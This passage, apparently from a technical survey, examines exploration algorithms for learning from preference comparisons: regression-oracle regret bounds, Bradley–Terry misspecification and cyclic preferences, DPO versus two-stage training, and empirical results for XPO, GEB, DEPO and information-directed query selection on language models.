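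The practical evidence is stronger. Large networks routinely reach a training loss near zero, even though finding the best weights is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) observes that developers solve enormous instances of this problem well enough, and attributes this to redundancy in the networks, diverse data and decades of accumulated tricks.

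For preference data, though, a training loss near zero can be a bad sign. If the better answer wins 70% of the time, the true reward function has an average log loss of 0.61. A network with a loss near zero has memorized which answer won each comparison, including the 30% that the worse answer won. This network minimizes the loss over all the functions it can represent, but that class is so large that the statistical guarantees are almost meaningless. Developers therefore stop training early or penalize large weights, and the result is no longer the minimizer that the theorems assume.

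The regression approach depends less on exact minimization. Foster and Rakhlin show that SquareCB works if the total squared distance between the oracle's predictions and the true averages is small on the inputs the learner meets. The same holds for MinMaxDB. The network can therefore have any architecture and weights far from optimal, and it can predict badly on pairs the learner never compares. This is the best reason to think a gradient-trained network could serve as the oracle.

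### An online guarantee for very wide networks

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, try to prove that gradient descent meets the online condition. After each outcome, their algorithm takes one gradient step and, if necessary, moves the weights back to within a set distance of their starting values. It also adds a small random perturbation to the network's output so that the loss has a unique minimum. The theorem requires the network's width to grow polynomially with the number of rounds T and no two inputs to overlap. The stated squared-error regret is of order log T, which would give SquareCB regret of order √(KT) for K actions, up to logarithmic factors.

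But this bound cannot hold for noisy outcomes, even though the paper's assumptions allow them. Suppose one answer always has a 70% chance of winning. Any prediction made before the outcome has an expected squared error of at least 0.21, which adds up to at least 210,000 over a million rounds. The proof compares the learner with a network wide enough to fit all million outcomes in hindsight with almost no error. The expected regret is then at least about 210,000, while log T is about 14. A second theorem, for log loss, excludes outcomes of exactly 0 or 1, which are the only outcomes a comparison can have.

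An earlier analysis of wide networks, which Deb and colleagues cite, gives regression regret of order √T. A bound of this type can still hold when outcomes are noisy if it compares the learner only with networks whose weights are within a fixed distance of the starting point, because such networks cannot fit arbitrary outcomes. The bandit algorithm's regret is then of order √K · T^(3/4). With ten actions and a million rounds, that is about 100,000, compared with about 3,000 for √(KT).

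Their experiments are more encouraging than the theory. They used networks with 100 hidden units, left out the perturbation, and tested them on six classification datasets. Every 500 rounds, they increased the frequency of the class the algorithm had predicted least accurately. The version trained with log loss had lower regret than four other neural methods on all six. However, each input had a single correct class, so the tests did not include the noise of human judgments.

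### How prediction error becomes regret

If the network only approximates the oracle, the effect on regret depends on the algorithm. MinMaxDB's guarantee is √(5 · K · T · Reg(T)), where Reg(T) is the total squared prediction error. If the average error per round is e, then Reg(T) = eT, and dividing the guarantee by T gives

average best-response regret ≤ √(5 · K · e).

For K = 10 and e = 0.001, the bound is about 0.22. Preferences run from −1 to 1, so the best reply to the learner wins at most 61% of the time. An e of 0.001 is already very accurate, since predicted win probabilities are typically off by 1.6 percentage points. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require an e of 0.00005, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 percentage points. With 1,000 actions and e = 0.001, the bound is 2.2, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1.

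If e stays constant, the regret bound grows in proportion to T. Because the error enters the bound under a square root, even small errors can increase the bound substantially, but it does not jump suddenly as the error grows. The bound does not depend on how the network computes its predictions.

Likelihood-based methods need an accurate fit. Suppose training ends with a total loss that is Δ above the minimum. A confidence set defined relative to this loss still contains the true function, but its tolerance has effectively grown from w to w + Δ. For a million functions and a 1% chance of failure, w is about 18. A gap of 0.001 per comparison makes Δ equal to 10 after 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 after a million. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that theorists typically assume an optimization error of 1/T so that it does not dominate. Logistic regression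 can achieve this in about log T iterations. For a neural network, the minimum loss is unknown, so developers cannot tell how large the gap is.

XPO is even more sensitive to optimization error. The weight on promised value, α, shrinks roughly as β/√T, so an optimizer that misses the lowest loss by e per comparison can lose about e√T in value per round, ignoring factors that depend on the reward range. With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that loss is about 1 per round.

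Greedy sampling can be less sensitive than the regression approach, but only when the penalty is strong, because its bound contains the factor exp(2/β)/β from the previous section.

| Approach | Meaning of e | Average shortfall per round, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Squared error in predicted preferences | √(K · e) |
| Greedy sampling | Squared error in rewards on past data | e · exp(2/β)/β |
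| Optimistic loss | Gap to the lowest loss, per comparison | e√T or more |
| Posterior sampling | Total variation error of each draw | e × the range of rewards |

For e = 0.001, greedy sampling loses about 0.007 at β = 1, but the bound is about five million at β = 0.1.

In the last row, e is the sampler's total variation error, not a prediction error. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable and agree on every past comparison, but disagree about a response the learner has never tried. A sampler that always draws the first function can predict the data perfectly, yet its total variation error is one half. Good predictions of past comparisons are therefore no evidence that a sampler explores properly.

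### Reward models that learn as comparisons arrive

Li, Qian and colleagues avoid repeated refitting with an update that uses each comparison once. The reward is linear in fixed features, taken from the last layer of a language model. The learner stores only the current weights θ and a matrix H that sums the curvature of past comparisons. For a new comparison with gradient g and curvature h at θ, it moves to

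θ − η(H + ηh)⁻¹g,

where η is a step size, and then projects the result back into the allowed range if necessary. Suppose there is one feature, θ = 0, H = 1 and η = 1, and an option whose feature is larger by 1 wins. Then g = −0.5 and h = 0.25, so the new weight is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The learner adds the curvature at the new weight, 0.24, to H and discards the comparison.

The time per update does not grow with the number of past comparisons, so the total time over T rounds is of order T. Refitting by maximum likelihood in every round takes on the order of T² log T. The update loses no statistical accuracy in theory, and the confidence set is smaller than that of a standard likelihood analysis by a factor of √κ.

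In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 4,096 features, the learner chose 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The one-pass method predicted 70.4% of held-out preferences correctly after 1,489 seconds of training, while refitting by maximum likelihood reached 69.8% after 4,982 seconds. When the comparisons were chosen at random, the one-pass method was less accurate than refitting, at 69.0% against 69.5%. These accuracy differences are small, so the main benefit of the one-pass method is speed.

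The theorem does not explain this result well. With 4,096 features and both feature vectors and weights of length at most 1, it sets the starting value of H to about 1.1 million in every direction, while 6,400 comparisons can add at most 6,400. The weights would hardly move, so the experiment presumably used much weaker regularization. The theory also requires fixed features, but the features of an 8-billion-parameter network trained in full would change during training. Such a network would also need a matrix with 6 × 10^19 entries.

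In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) do train the full network. Their reward model starts from a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters, and a gradient step updates all its weights after every 64 comparisons, for a total of 3,125 updates over 200,000 comparisons. They also tested a version that collects 25,600 comparisons at a time and then refits the reward model from its initial weights on all the data so far. They note that more frequent refits improve results but soon require too much computation.

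The policies trained with the continually updated reward model did much better than those trained on a fixed dataset, so a warm start did not ruin the reward model. But the two methods also collected different responses, and Asghari and colleagues report how often the final policies win, which does not measure how accurately the reward model predicted each comparison.

### Measuring the oracle on a real reward model

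Developers could measure the error e directly. Before each outcome arrives, they would record the reward model's predicted win probability for the pair the algorithm chose. At the end, they would add up the squared prediction errors and subtract those of the best model in hindsight, such as one trained from scratch on all the comparisons.

The hindsight model could score well by memorizing the outcomes. One way to prevent this is to collect a second, independent judgment of each pair and use it only to score the two models. The excess error is small compared with the noise in these judgments, so estimating it takes many pairs, about 13,000 for a standard error of 0.0005 if preferences are near 70% and the true excess is 0.001.

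A simulated judge makes the test much easier. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model computes a win probability for each pair and samples the outcome using that probability. Comparing the learner's predictions with these probabilities would give the squared error without noise from the outcomes.

The growth of the total excess matters more than its size at any one point. If the excess rises from 20 after 10,000 comparisons to 28 after 20,000, it is growing roughly as √T, and the average error per round is shrinking. If it rises to 40, the average is constant and MinMaxDB's regret bound grows in proportion to T. With a simulated judge, developers can measure the error against both the true probabilities and the best model in hindsight. If the error keeps growing only against the true probabilities, that suggests the model class leaves out the true preferences. If it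 also keeps growing against the hindsight model, that suggests a problem with the online training.

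## What happens when the true preferences lie outside the model class

Even a perfect optimizer cannot find a function that its class does not contain. Nearly all the guarantees so far assume realizability, but of different things:

| What the class must contain | Algorithms | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The win probability of every pair | PbOP, MinMaxDB, AURORA | The model is linear in length, but extra length helps short answers and hurts long ones |
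| A reward function that explains all comparisons | GINOP, P2R, PR-LSVI, RPO | Preferences are cyclic, or annotators differ |
| The best regularized policy | XPO | The model can recognize a good answer but cannot produce one |
| The true function, drawn from a known prior | PbTS, PSPL | The prior gives the true function zero probability |

The first assumption is the weakest one about human judges. Saha and Krishnamurthy require only that the class contain the average preference matrix for each context, so annotators may disagree and the averages may be cyclic. Their theorem also extends to preferences that drift slowly, if the regression oracle can track the drift.

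The Bradley–Terry model can fail even when no two annotators hold opposite views. Suppose half the annotators know the subject and see a reward gap of 4 between A and B and another gap of 4 between B and C, while the other half guess. Then A beats B 74% of the time, and B beats C 74% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches these two rates predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the true rate is 75%.

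A single judge's preferences can also be cyclic. According to the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), this happens when options have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. For example, a judge may prefer the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is clearly more accurate. If answers A, B and C increase in both length and accuracy, the judge may prefer A to B and B to C for being shorter, but C to A for being clearly more accurate.

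XPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the best regularized policy. The second assumption can fail even when the reward is simple. For example, a small reward model can check whether two numbers multiply to a given product, but a policy that earns this reward has to factor the product. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), this happens because the best policy must account at every token for the rewards of all possible continuations, weighted by how likely the reference model is to produce them.

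If the prior gives the true preferences zero probability, no amount of data can raise that probability. The posterior settles on the candidates that best match the data, and if these agree on the best action, the learner stops exploring even if they are all wrong.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit makes of a cycle

Preferences are not transitive in the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that in such cases maximum likelihood converges to the transitive model closest to the truth in KL divergence. Which model is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

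At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Let n_AB be the number of comparisons between A and B, and p_AB = σ(r_A − r_B) the predicted chance that A wins, and similarly for the other pairs. The condition is then

n_AB(2/3 − p_AB) = n_BC(2/3 − p_BC) = n_CA(2/3 − p_CA).

The three reward gaps must also add up to zero. If all pairs are equally common, the only solution is equal rewards, so the model gives each option a 50% chance of winning every comparison. The next table shows what happens when C and A are compared less often. The last column assumes a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a reference model that picks each option one third of the time.

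| C–A comparisons per 100 of each other pair | Predicted chance that A beats C | Policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 51% | 42% |
| 50 | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 74% | 99% |
| 0 | 80% | 99.9% |

A actually beats C only 33% of the time. Leaving out the A–B comparisons instead would put B first, and leaving out B–C would put C first, so the choice of pairs determines which one ranks first. Collecting more data with the same mix of pairs does not help.

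An online learner selects the pairs itself. Suppose it compares its current favourite equally often with each of the other two options and refits the model on each new batch. If the favourite is A, the batch contains no B–C comparisons, and the new fit ranks C first. C becomes the favourite, then B, then A again. Over time the learner plays each option a third of the time, which in this symmetric case matches the von Neumann winner, but each favourite loses to its replacement two times in three.

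### Learning without realizability

Saha and Krishnamurthy state that without realizability, no learner can guarantee best-response regret that grows more slowly than T. They do not prove this, but a simple example shows why. Suppose each round has a new context, and a coin flip decides which of two actions always wins in it. The learner cannot predict the winner from past rounds, so on average it gives the losing action a probability of one half. The rival knows which action wins, so its average advantage is 1/2 per round.

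Competing with a fixed set of policies is easier, and SparringEXP4.P achieves √T regret against such a set without assuming realizability. Because it stores a weight for every policy, Saha and Krishnamurthy ask whether an algorithm could get the same rate using only an optimization oracle. They show that the usual proof for ordinary bandits does not work in this setting.

That proof requires the learner to estimate the regret of every policy to within a factor of two, plus an error of c/√t after t rounds. Suppose there is a single context and three actions, A, B and C. A always beats B, A and C are evenly matched, and B has a small advantage ε over C. The best action is A, and C has a regret of ε because B is its strongest opponent. The learner can estimate ε only by comparing B with C, but playing B incurs high regret because B always loses to A.

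To tell an advantage of c/√T from one of 8c/√T, the learner must compare B with C on the order of T/c² times. With c = 10, that is 10,000 times in a million rounds and a million times in 100 million rounds, while √T grows only from 1,000 to 10,000. An ordinary bandit learner avoids this problem because it can measure C's loss by playing C, which is nearly as good as A.

Saha and Krishnamurthy call this a weak form of hardness. In the example, a learner can always play A without finding out how good C is. The argument therefore rules out a method of proof but does not rule out an algorithm.

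The proof by Banihashem and Hajiaghayi instead bounds how much a single observation can change the algorithm's random choice of action, so it doesn't need accurate regret estimates for every policy. This makes the barrier look less serious than it did in 2021, when Saha and Krishnamurthy wrote that all such algorithms relied on similar estimates. But the new theorem does not cover two copies of the algorithm competing against each other. No algorithm for comparisons seems to have achieved √T regret with an optimization oracle and without assuming realizability, so the question remains open.

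### The cost of a small error in the class

A less drastic assumption is that some function in the class comes within ε of the truth on every input. Foster and Rakhlin prove that this error adds at most order ε√K·T to SquareCB's regret for K actions, if the learner knows ε and sets γ accordingly. The average regret then levels off at about ε√K instead of shrinking to zero.

There seems to be no published version of this result for comparisons, but the proof of MinMaxDB yields one almost immediately. Its per-round inequality holds for any true preferences. If the class is off by at most ε, the oracle's total expected squared error is at most Reg(T) + ε²T. Using this in place of Reg(T) gives

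best-response regret ≤ √(5KT · (Reg(T) + ε²T)) ≤ √(5KT · Reg(T)) + ε√(5K) · T,

provided that the resulting γ is at least 2K. Suppose the best function in the class is off by one percentage point in win probability, which is ε = 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1. With ten actions, the second term is 0.14 per round, so it allows the best reply to win up to 57% of the time.

A learner that wrongly assumes ε = 0 sets γ too high and relies too heavily on its predictions. For ten actions, a million functions and a million rounds, the right γ for ε = 0.02 is about 680, and the regret bound is 0.15 per round. The γ for a realizable class is about 2,700, which doubles the bound to 0.30. With 100 million rounds, the γ for a realizable class rises to 27,000, and the bound exceeds 1.

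The learner cannot easily measure ε, because that seems to require knowing the true average losses. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, therefore run several copies of the algorithm with different settings under a master algorithm that shifts towards the copies with lower losses. The regret is the same as if ε were known, up to logarithmic factors. Their ε is an average over the contexts that occur, so a few badly modelled contexts have a limited effect on the regret. For linear losses with d features and many actions, the extra regret is of order ε√d·T, and they cite a lower bound showing that no algorithm can do better.

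The algorithm in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) needs only an offline oracle, without a master algorithm. It returns to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing its regret. *Taming the Monster Every Context* also extends its guarantee for offline oracles to misspecified classes.

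These methods don't transfer directly to comparisons. A master algorithm has to measure how well each copy is doing, but MinMaxDB draws both actions from the same distribution, so the first action wins half the time on average however bad the distribution is. The master could compare the copies with each other, but this would only show which copy is better, not how much either would lose to its best reply.

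For algorithms that rely on a reward function, the nearest result is about imperfect annotators. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume an ideal judge with a reward function and M annotators, each of whom may deviate from the judge's win probabilities by a total of at most ω over T episodes. Their algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, which they prove is optimal up to logarithmic factors. They also show that treating the labels as unbiased can lead to regret of order ω√T, up to a maximum of order T.

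With ten annotators, a million episodes and ω = 1,000, the first bound is about 1,300, while a learner that ignores the misspecification can lose on the order of a million. However, ω = 1,000 allows an average deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. A constant bias of five points raises ω to 50,000, and extra annotators then hardly help. The algorithm also plans optimistically over a confidence set, which brings back the computational problem.

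Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study learning with a KL penalty, which other work on misspecification leaves out. Their learner observes numerical rewards, and their main guarantees hold only if it is given the misspecification error in advance.

### DPO depends on which pairs people compare

DPO also has a reward class, an implicit one made up of the functions β log(π/π_ref) for all policies π that the network can represent. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO returns the member of this class that minimizes the KL divergence between its win probabilities and those of the true reward, weighted by how often each pair appears. If the true reward is outside the class, the result depends on these weights, as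 it did in the cycle. Here, though, the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and the misspecification comes from the policy class.

Their example has three responses worth 2, 1 and 0, and a reference model that gives each of them one third of the time. The policy has a single parameter, which raises the encoded reward of the middle response by as much as it lowers that of the best one. The encoded reward of the worst response stays fixed. The table shows what DPO learns from unlimited data with β = 1:

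| Pairs that dominate the data | Probability of the best response | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Middle and worst | 9% | 0.58 |
| Best and middle | 51% | 1.12 |
| Best and worst | 87% | 1.09 |
| All pairs equally | 48% | 1.11 |
| (Reference model, no training) | 33% | 1.00 |
| (Best policy in the class) | 67% | 1.15 |

If most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO correctly learns that the middle one is better by 1. This policy class can represent that only by lowering the probability of the best response, so training makes the model worse than at the start. The reference model produces all three responses equally often, so poor coverage is not the cause. An accurate reward model followed by policy optimization would find the best policy in the class.

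The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO then moves probability towards responses that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. This can give a very different result from two-stage training.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra reward variable that helps fit the comparisons but is not used in the final policy. A penalty restricts these variables to reward differences that would not change the best policy in the class. In the example, the extra rewards of the best and middle responses must be equal. The model can then match the true rewards exactly, and it reaches 1.12 whichever pairs are most common in the data, as long as every pair appears. It falls short of 1.15 because the theory is exact only in the limit of large β.

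They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage is large, but it doesn't prove that misspecification was the reason, since extra variables for every response could also absorb noise in the labels.

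### Two-stage or direct training

Shi, Song and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy for it. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, so that any difference comes from the model classes:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good |
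| **Policy class does not** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

Collecting comparisons online doesn't always help. In one constructed case where only the policy class is too small, Online DPO does no better than DPO, even with a sampling method designed to speed it up. When the reward and policy classes are too small in the same way, the two offline methods perform equally well, and Online DPO can beat both because it collects its data from the current policy.

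Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and another model served as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. The winner in each case matched the theory's prediction, although the tests were small, with three runs each.

They also argue that two-stage training needs less data when the reward depends on only k of d features, because the best policy may depend on all d. After n comparisons, the error of the reward model is of order k log(d)/n, compared with d/n for DPO. With 4,096 features, of which 5% matter, the reward model's error is smaller by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants. But achieving this rate requires searching over sets of features. The error bound for their computationally efficient estimator is of order √(k log(d)/n), which is never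 smaller than d/n in the range of n where their lower bound for DPO applies. So the advantage is proven only for the estimator that is hard to compute. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward training did predict preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

### Richer classes

A general preference model can represent cycles, and a larger network can reduce ε, but a richer class needs more data. The bound for MinMaxDB captures this tradeoff in the sum Reg(T)/T + ε², where Reg(T) is about d log(T/d) for linear functions of d features. With 100,000 comparisons, going from ten features to 1,000 improves the bound only if the smaller class was off by more than about 11 percentage points in win probability. With ten million comparisons, an error of 1.5 points is enough.

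Foster and Rakhlin show that for neural networks with suitably bounded weights, the optimal worst-case regret with numerical losses is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. They prove the lower bound for a slightly modified class. Real preferences may be much easier to learn than this worst case.

Shi, Song and colleagues point out that direct methods also often need a policy larger than the reward model to avoid misspecification, and a larger policy needs more data.

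A general preference model also takes more computation because it has to evaluate pairs of responses, and the learner then has to solve for a von Neumann winner instead of picking the highest score. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) offers a compromise and includes an error analysis. It assumes that the matrix of win probabilities has approximately low rank, so a few numbers per response approximately describe all its matchups. If a network computes these numbers from the response alone, it needs only one evaluation per response and can still represent cycles.

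## What experiments show about exploration in implemented systems

Nobody can confirm that a large network and a group of human judges meet the theorems' assumptions, so the practical case for deliberate exploration depends on experiments. The natural baseline is on-policy sampling, in which the learner draws both responses from its current policy, gets a judgment of which is better, and retrains. Researchers have tried to improve on this by changing what the policy produces, through exploration bonuses or random noise, and by choosing which of the available responses to ask about, which is called query selection.

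### Small control tasks

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested RPO on a simulated cart-pole, where the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The task's built-in reward generated the preferences, and PPO, run for 30 training steps per round, served as the planning oracle. Over ten runs, RPO and two batched variants did about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The variant that uses experimental design to select comparisons earned the highest reward and needed many fewer comparisons than the other two.

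RPO therefore works with an ordinary planner, but this test doesn't show that its noise helps, because it includes no version that plans for the best-fitting reward without noise. The evidence for experimental design is better, since the test includes batched variants with and without it.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies query selection for a fixed dataset of trajectories without rewards. The learner cannot collect new trajectories, so it can explore only through its choice of queries. OPRIDE trains several reward models by bootstrapping, as PSPL does, and fits a value function to each. It then asks for a preference between the two trajectories whose difference in value these functions disagree about most. Using values instead of rewards helps it avoid queries about states that don't matter to the best policy.

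Yang and colleagues report strong results for OPRIDE on simulated locomotion, manipulation and navigation tasks, with as few as ten comparisons on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Its lead over earlier methods may not be due to query selection alone, because OPRIDE also gives less weight to future rewards where its value estimates vary a lot, which makes the final policy more cautious.

### Bonuses in the training loss

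Three studies tested exploration bonuses on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers trained each model in three rounds. In every round, the current model answered a large batch of prompts, another model judged pairs of answers, and the researchers retrained the current model on the results. The baseline was iterative DPO, which is Online DPO with large batches and no bonus.

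| Bonus | Starting model | Judge | Comparisons | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Pairwise preference model | About 60,000 | One |
| GEB | Llama-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Reward model | Three batches of UltraFeedback prompts | One, then five repeats |
| DEPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Reward model | Three batches of UltraFeedback prompts | Not stated |

After three rounds, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, compared with 27.3% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, XPO scored 27.2% and DPO 24.9%. XPO was ahead on all seven benchmarks in the main comparison but behind on all four in the appendix. Xie and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and warn that scores on the chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds. Leads of about 2 points in a single run could be due to chance.

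The XPO bonus had its largest weight in the first round, half that weight in the second and none in the third. Any lead that exploration gave the final model must therefore come from the first two rounds, for instance through the data they produced. After the first round, XPO was slightly behind DPO on both chat benchmarks.

Xie and colleagues also note that XPO performed comparably to an earlier model whose developers had generated four times as many responses. But DPO without the exploration bonus already scored higher than that model on Arena-Hard (24.9% versus 23.1%), so the bonus does not explain why fewer responses were enough.

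Li and colleagues compared more bonuses. They measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts:

| Method | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

On average, SELM, XPO and VPO were 0.1 points worse than DPO. In five runs, the three versions of GEB beat DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

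However, Li and colleagues picked the best of five bonus weights for GEB, while DPO has no such weight. Even if the weights made no difference, the best of five runs would score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. The repeats avoid this bias only if Li and colleagues fixed the weights beforehand.

I also doubt that exploration caused the whole gain. GEB's bonus applies only to losing responses, whose probability DPO already lowers, so it may act partly as a stronger penalty on them. Performance stayed stable when the bonus was anywhere from a millionth to a hundredth the size of the main loss, and a term as small as a millionth should hardly affect training. Models trained with GEB produced more responses that were unlikely under the reference model, but the share of distinct two-word sequences in their output stayed at about 27%.

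GEB helped more when correct answers were rare. Li and colleagues trained models on 12,000 maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts. Each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, as checked by a program. The trained models had 16 attempts at each problem in several tests. On OlympiadBench, DPO solved 57.8% of the problems and GEB solved 64.6% to 65.8%. On AIME 2025, DPO solved 23.2% and GEB solved 28.2% to 29.5%.

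This is the best evidence for exploration bonuses in language models, because theory predicts that on-policy sampling does badly when the reference model rarely produces good responses. Still, the five repeats did not cover this test, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds also favours models with more varied answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO, the method on which SE-POPO builds. On held-out prompts, DEPO beat the starting model 74.1% of the time, compared with 73.2% for POPO, 72.9% for XPO and 72.5% for DPO. The differences were larger on AlpacaEval 2, where DEPO scored 41.6%, POPO 40.1%, XPO 38.2% and DPO 36.1%. Zhang and colleagues report margins of about 0.6 points for these figures but not the number of runs behind them.

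DEPO's advantage depends on the bonus weight. Its win rate on held-out prompts fell to 72.4% at twice the chosen weight and to 72.2% at a tenth of it, both slightly below DPO's. It is also unclear why DEPO should beat POPO, since the uncertainty term that distinguishes them has little effect on DEPO's practical loss.

A central prediction of the theory is that exploration matters more when β is small. Zhang and colleagues ran DEPO with β at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 and found win rates between 92.1% and 92.8% on a second set of prompts. They report no DPO results at matching values of β, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction.

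In a further test on programming problems, the program that passed more test cases won each comparison. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as the starting model, DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium problems and DPO solved 14.5%. DEPO's lead was smaller on the hard problems, where exploration should matter most: it solved 9.7%, compared with 8.7% for DPO.

XPO is the only bonus that appears in all three studies. It beat DPO by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the two chat benchmarks in its own study. In Li and colleagues' study, it beat DPO by 1.3 points on one model and trailed it by 0.7 points on the other. In Zhang and colleagues' two tests above, its lead was 0.4 and 2.1 points.

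These leads correspond to small savings in comparisons. If win rates rise steadily within each round and the rounds are equally large, DEPO reached DPO's final win rate on held-out prompts about 70% of the way through its third round, saving about 10% of the comparisons. The same calculation gives savings of 16% on the second set of prompts, and 14% to 19% for XPO on the chat benchmarks in its study.

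### Choosing which responses to compare

Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, report a much larger saving. In their experiments with Gemma and up to 200,000 comparisons, the simulated judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They compared four methods:

- Offline training draws all responses from the starting model, then fits a reward model and trains the policy once.
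- Periodic training repeats this after every 25,600 comparisons, with new responses from the latest policy.
- Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it draws 16 responses and asks about two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration also updates after every 64 comparisons, but it asks about the two responses whose comparison it is most uncertain about.

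The last method measures this uncertainty by adding an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. It selects the pair of answers for which the networks' predicted win probabilities vary most. For a prompt about whether a remark on drinking water was positive or negative, it selected "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the model would learn almost nothing from a judgment between them. Random selection wastes some comparisons on such pairs.

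Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction combines the effects of online updating and exploration, because offline training does neither. Contrasting the two methods that update after every 64 comparisons comes closest to isolating the effect of exploration. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains, but they show this contrast only as plotted curves and don't state how many fewer comparisons exploration requires by itself. They also don't report the number of runs.

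Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. They also tried training the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, but could not make this competitive. That result counts against the general approach behind DPO and XPO, though Asghari and colleagues don't specify which direct methods they tried.

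The reduction in comparisons relative to offline training is projected to reach a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons. Offline training would need a billion to match that performance, 5,000 times as many as in the largest actual run. The projection assumes that the win rates of both methods keep approaching 100% along fitted power-law curves.

A large saving from query selection is plausible because all 16 responses come from the current policy, so the method does not have to find responses that the policy almost never produces. Like SpannerSampling, it generates more text and uses fewer preference queries. However, its exploration is limited. When generating responses to compare, the policy picks each token from its five most probable options, so a good response that needs a less probable token will never appear.

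According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier studies of active exploration reported savings by factors of two to five on narrower sets of prompts. Some of these studies used direct methods, and some, by the same group, trained only the reward model.

### Departures from the theorems

None of these systems implements its theory exactly:

| Method | What the theory assumes | What the researchers ran | Does the guarantee apply? |
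|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | A planner that comes within 1/√T of the best policy | 30 PPO steps per round | Only if PPO plans that well |
| OPRIDE | A confidence set, and a choice between policies that might be optimal | An ensemble, and a choice between trajectories in the dataset | No |
| XPO | An exact minimizer, a fixed positive bonus weight, and one response from a fixed policy | Two passes of gradient training per batch, a weight that falls to zero, and both responses from the current policy | No |
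| GEB | A bonus averaged over reference responses | A bonus on losing responses only, with a tuned weight | There is no regret bound |
| DEPO | An exact maximizer, rewards linear in known features, and a bonus averaged over new responses | Gradient training, features from a frozen network, and a rescaled bonus on past pairs | No |
| Information-directed exploration | No theorem | An ensemble that selects among 16 responses | There is no regret bound |

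Xie and colleagues state that XPO's guarantee still holds with a few large batches instead of many small ones. Drawing both responses from the current policy is a more serious departure, because it can cause too little exploration when β is small.

In practice, though, drawing both responses from the current policy may work better, even though this sampling rule lacks a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of generating pairs for DEPO. When both responses came from the current policy, the final win rate was 92.5%. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference model, it was 91.7%, and the average reward was much lower. They suggest that two responses from the current policy give closer and more informative comparisons. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a weak sampler causes exponential factors.

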